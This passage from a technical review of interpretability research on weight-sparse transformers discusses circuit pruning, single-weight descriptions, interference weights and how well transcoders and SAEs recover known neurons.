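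These failures concern the pruning method, and Drori does not take them as evidence against sparse training. They also apply less directly to the circuits for Python code, because Drori set removed nodes to zero, which usually gave smaller circuits than setting them to their means. A correct prediction about the unpruned model also supports the bracket circuit. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that circuits are much harder to find if removed nodes are given values from other real inputs instead of their means. Sparse weights make the candidate parts easier to read, but which parts make up a circuit depends on the ablation rule, as it did for VPD's pronoun circuits.

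### Describing when a weight matters

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, started from single weights instead of tasks. For each weight they sampled from a model's MLPs, they asked whether one short description could predict when the weight matters:

1. Set the weight to zero and measure how much the prediction changes at every position in a body of text.
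2. Give a language model the passages that account for 90% of the total change, and ask for a short Python function that picks out such positions. Repeat this to get 100 candidates.
3. Restore the weight only where the function is true, then only where it is false, and measure the loss both times.

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3404. Restoring it at the positions where the description applies lowers the loss to 2.3401, which undoes 75% of the increase. Restoring it at all other positions instead lowers the loss to 2.3403, which undoes 25%. This description just passes, because the researchers required the first figure to be at least 75% and the second at most 25%. They also rejected descriptions that applied to more than half of all positions. A description that picked half the positions at random would undo about 50% of the increase in both cases and fail.

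They tested the sparse Python model, Drori's sparse and dense story models, and Pythia-70M, a small dense model. The table excludes weights that are exactly zero. In the strictest test, a description had to work reliably on average over ten new samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the description | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
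| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70M | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim summarize the success rate in sparse models as 12% to 31%, but it depends on the test and on which language model writes the descriptions. Changing the language model shifted the rates by up to 30 percentage points. The order of the four models stayed the same throughout. Weights with large effects were easier to describe, and about a quarter of those in the sparse models passed the strictest test.

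Dense models' weights may still contain meaningful pieces despite the low rates. A single entry in an MLP's input matrix connects a neuron to one coordinate of the residual stream, and in a dense model that coordinate is arbitrary. Parameter decomposition therefore looks for pieces that combine many entries. The result shows that sparse training makes some individual entries meaningful.

Most successful descriptions are simple. One weight in the Python model matters almost exactly when the current word is "import" or "from". The importance of another, in the circuit for closing strings, depends on whether an earlier quote is still open. Its best description scored −0.98 when the function could use only the current token, and 0.83 when it could also use up to eight earlier tokens. Weights whose role depends on meaning or distant text would probably fail the test even if that role were clear.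 The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

Even here, neurons and weights don't always divide the model in the same way. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights, with different weights mattering for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. A neuron in the sparse story model responds to verbs such as "whispered" and "announced". Some of its input weights respond to speech verbs, while others keep it from responding to "thought", "believed" or "would". "Speech-verb detector" describes the combined effect of these weights, but removing one would change only part of that effect.

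### Connections that superposition creates

The connections between a network's features can be misleading even when the features themselves are readable. The strength of a direct connection depends on how much the direction one feature writes to overlaps with the direction another reads from, and superposition makes even the directions of unrelated features overlap.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied these connections in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features, kept the transcoder's error as a separate correction, and calculated every connection between input tokens, positions, features and output tokens. This gave 331 million connections, called virtual weights, which all pass through a stream of only 256 dimensions. An interference weight is a virtual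 weight that does nothing useful or makes predictions worse.

Their main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct connection from "IN" to an output token is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse.

Size alone therefore doesn't show which connections matter, so Turner and colleagues measured two other properties. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when they remove a virtual weight, and it is negative for harmful ones. This is the more direct measure, but it is costly to compute for many of the weights. Effectiveness estimates how much a weight changes the output probabilities, whether for better or worse. For a connection of size w to an output token, it is

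½ w² × the average of s² p(1 − p)

where s is the strength of the source and p is the probability the model gives that token. Suppose the source has a strength of 1. A connection of size 2 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 then scores about 0.0002, while one of size 1 to a token with a probability of 0.3 scores 0.105. The smaller connection is about 500 times more effective because its target is a plausible next token. When the researchers ranked the connections from "IN" by effectiveness, "E" rose to second place and "utions" dropped far down the list.

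Large weights sometimes helped explain a feature, as with a feature for Chinese text whose largest connections promoted parts of Chinese characters. Other large weights were offset by opposing signals. For example, the largest positive connections to a feature for line breaks in code came from positions in the text, but the same positions sent an almost equal and opposite signal through attention. Someone who read only the largest weights would think the feature depended on position.

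Across the whole model, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, while moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But in a random sample, 47.6% of the virtual weights were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take 2.4% of the virtual weights, or about 8 million connections, which is nearly three times the number of parameters in the model.

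The researchers suspect that a different set of features would give a sparser account, and they note that some of their transcoder's features are polysemantic. But the "utions" connection doesn't depend on the transcoder, because it runs directly from an input token to an output token. The researchers also expect similar interference between the components found by VPD.

A virtual weight is a product of the model's matrices, and no edit to the original parameters removes just one, so it is not a piece of the model's weights in the sense that parameter decomposition requires. Weight-sparse training avoids this problem by setting most connections to zero. The forum post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* calls this the method's big advantage.

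### Recovering parts that are known in advance

Limiting the number of active neurons, instead of the number of weights, makes it possible to test feature dictionaries. *Sparse Transformer*, from October 2026, describes a five-layer model trained on children's stories. Each of its MLPs has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight largest activations at each token position. The MLP's output is therefore exactly a sum of eight known directions, scaled by their activations, which is the kind of sum an SAE is trained to find.

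The neurons are also easier to interpret. A language model described 100 of them and used its descriptions to predict when they would be active. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing. For neurons in a dense model of the same width, it was right 66.7% of the time, so extra width alone doesn't explain the result.

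For one layer, the researchers trained an SAE on the MLP's outputs and a transcoder to predict those outputs from the MLP's inputs. Both had 8,192 features, with eight active at a time, so each dictionary was large enough to contain the correct answer. The researchers matched every neuron's output direction to the closest direction in each dictionary. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder, 52.6% higher than the SAE's 0.465. The transcoder also had about a quarter of the SAE's reconstruction error.

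This is surprising because only the SAE receives the vector it has to reproduce. The researchers suggest that an SAE can describe the outputs in a convenient way that differs from how the MLP produced them. A transcoder has to connect each output to the input that caused it, which rules out some of these descriptions.

A transcoder could have an unfair advantage here because it has the same form as this MLP, so the researchers tried other numbers of active features and other ways of selecting them. The transcoder stayed ahead, with 0.661 against 0.378 when only four features could be active. But in every version, each feature still reads one direction, applies a threshold and writes another, as a neuron does. The test may therefore be less informative about computations that don't have this form, such as those in attention.

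The better score, a cosine of 0.709, is also far from an exact match. By Li's formula, a typical neuron's closest match at best leaves about half of the neuron's contribution unaccounted for.

### Do ordinary models have such parts?

The main objection to all this work is that training may have created the agreement. Limiting a model to a few weights favors neurons that each do something simple. An ordinary model has no such limit and can perform better by mixing computations, so finding clear parts in a sparse model doesn't show that a dense one has them too.

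Gao and colleagues tried to connect sparse and dense models by training a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one. They also trained "bridges", which convert each model's activations into the other's before every attention and MLP block. Mixed runs, which start in one model and finish in the other, were trained to match the dense model's predictions. The researchers then edited the sparse model's quote-type channel as if a double-quoted string had opened with a single quote, used a bridge to convert the edit, and applied it to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model treat a line of code as the start of a loop, had a weaker effect.

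The dense model must therefore respond to some direction related to the type of quote. But the bridges match the two models only between blocks, so a dense block could produce the same output by different steps. Changing an activation can also have the intended effect through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, as Makelov and colleagues showed. The shared mistake on long lists is independent evidence, because researchers predicted it from the bracket circuit without using a bridge. It suggests that the dense models also average over the text, though other mechanisms could cause the same mistake.

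The sparse-transformer testbed suggests how clear parts could be hidden in a dense network. The researchers trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one with 8,192. Each dense neuron had to do the work of many sparse ones, about 150 of which accounted for 80% of its activity. One dense neuron combined body parts after "own", verbs after "they" and time expressions after "upon". The dense neurons' weights also resembled weighted averages of the sparse neurons' weights, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.60, versus 0.15 for shuffled pairs. This shows that compressing a sparse layer can produce polysemantic neurons, but ordinary models don't learn by copying a sparse one.

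Starting from an ordinary model partly avoids the objection. Yan and colleagues compared their sparse factorization of GPT-2 with a weight-sparse model trained from scratch, each with 26.8 million nonzero weights. Once retrained, the factorized model almost exactly matched the other model's loss of 3.45 with less than 1% as much text, not counting the text GPT-2 had already learned from. On two of four tasks, the models needed circuits of similar size. On the other two, removing the circuits found in the model trained from scratch did almost no damage, so those circuits were not necessary.

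An ordinary model can thus be close to one with sparse connections, though about a third of the weights in this comparison were nonzero, far more than the one in 1,000 in the sparsest Python models. It is also still unclear whether the retrained parts are GPT-2's own. Sparse weights don't guarantee simpler computation. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning a vision transformer made its weights, but not its computation, more modular.

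Some ordinary models have useful parts without this training, such as the MLP neurons that match transcoder features. It is harder to test whether their other computations also have sparse parts, because there is no known answer to check against. The dense copy of the sparse MLP partly solves this problem, because researchers could run transcoders and parameter decomposition on it and see whether these methods recover the original's neurons. A failure would still be hard to interpret, since the copy has an error of about 8% and may compute some things differently from the original.
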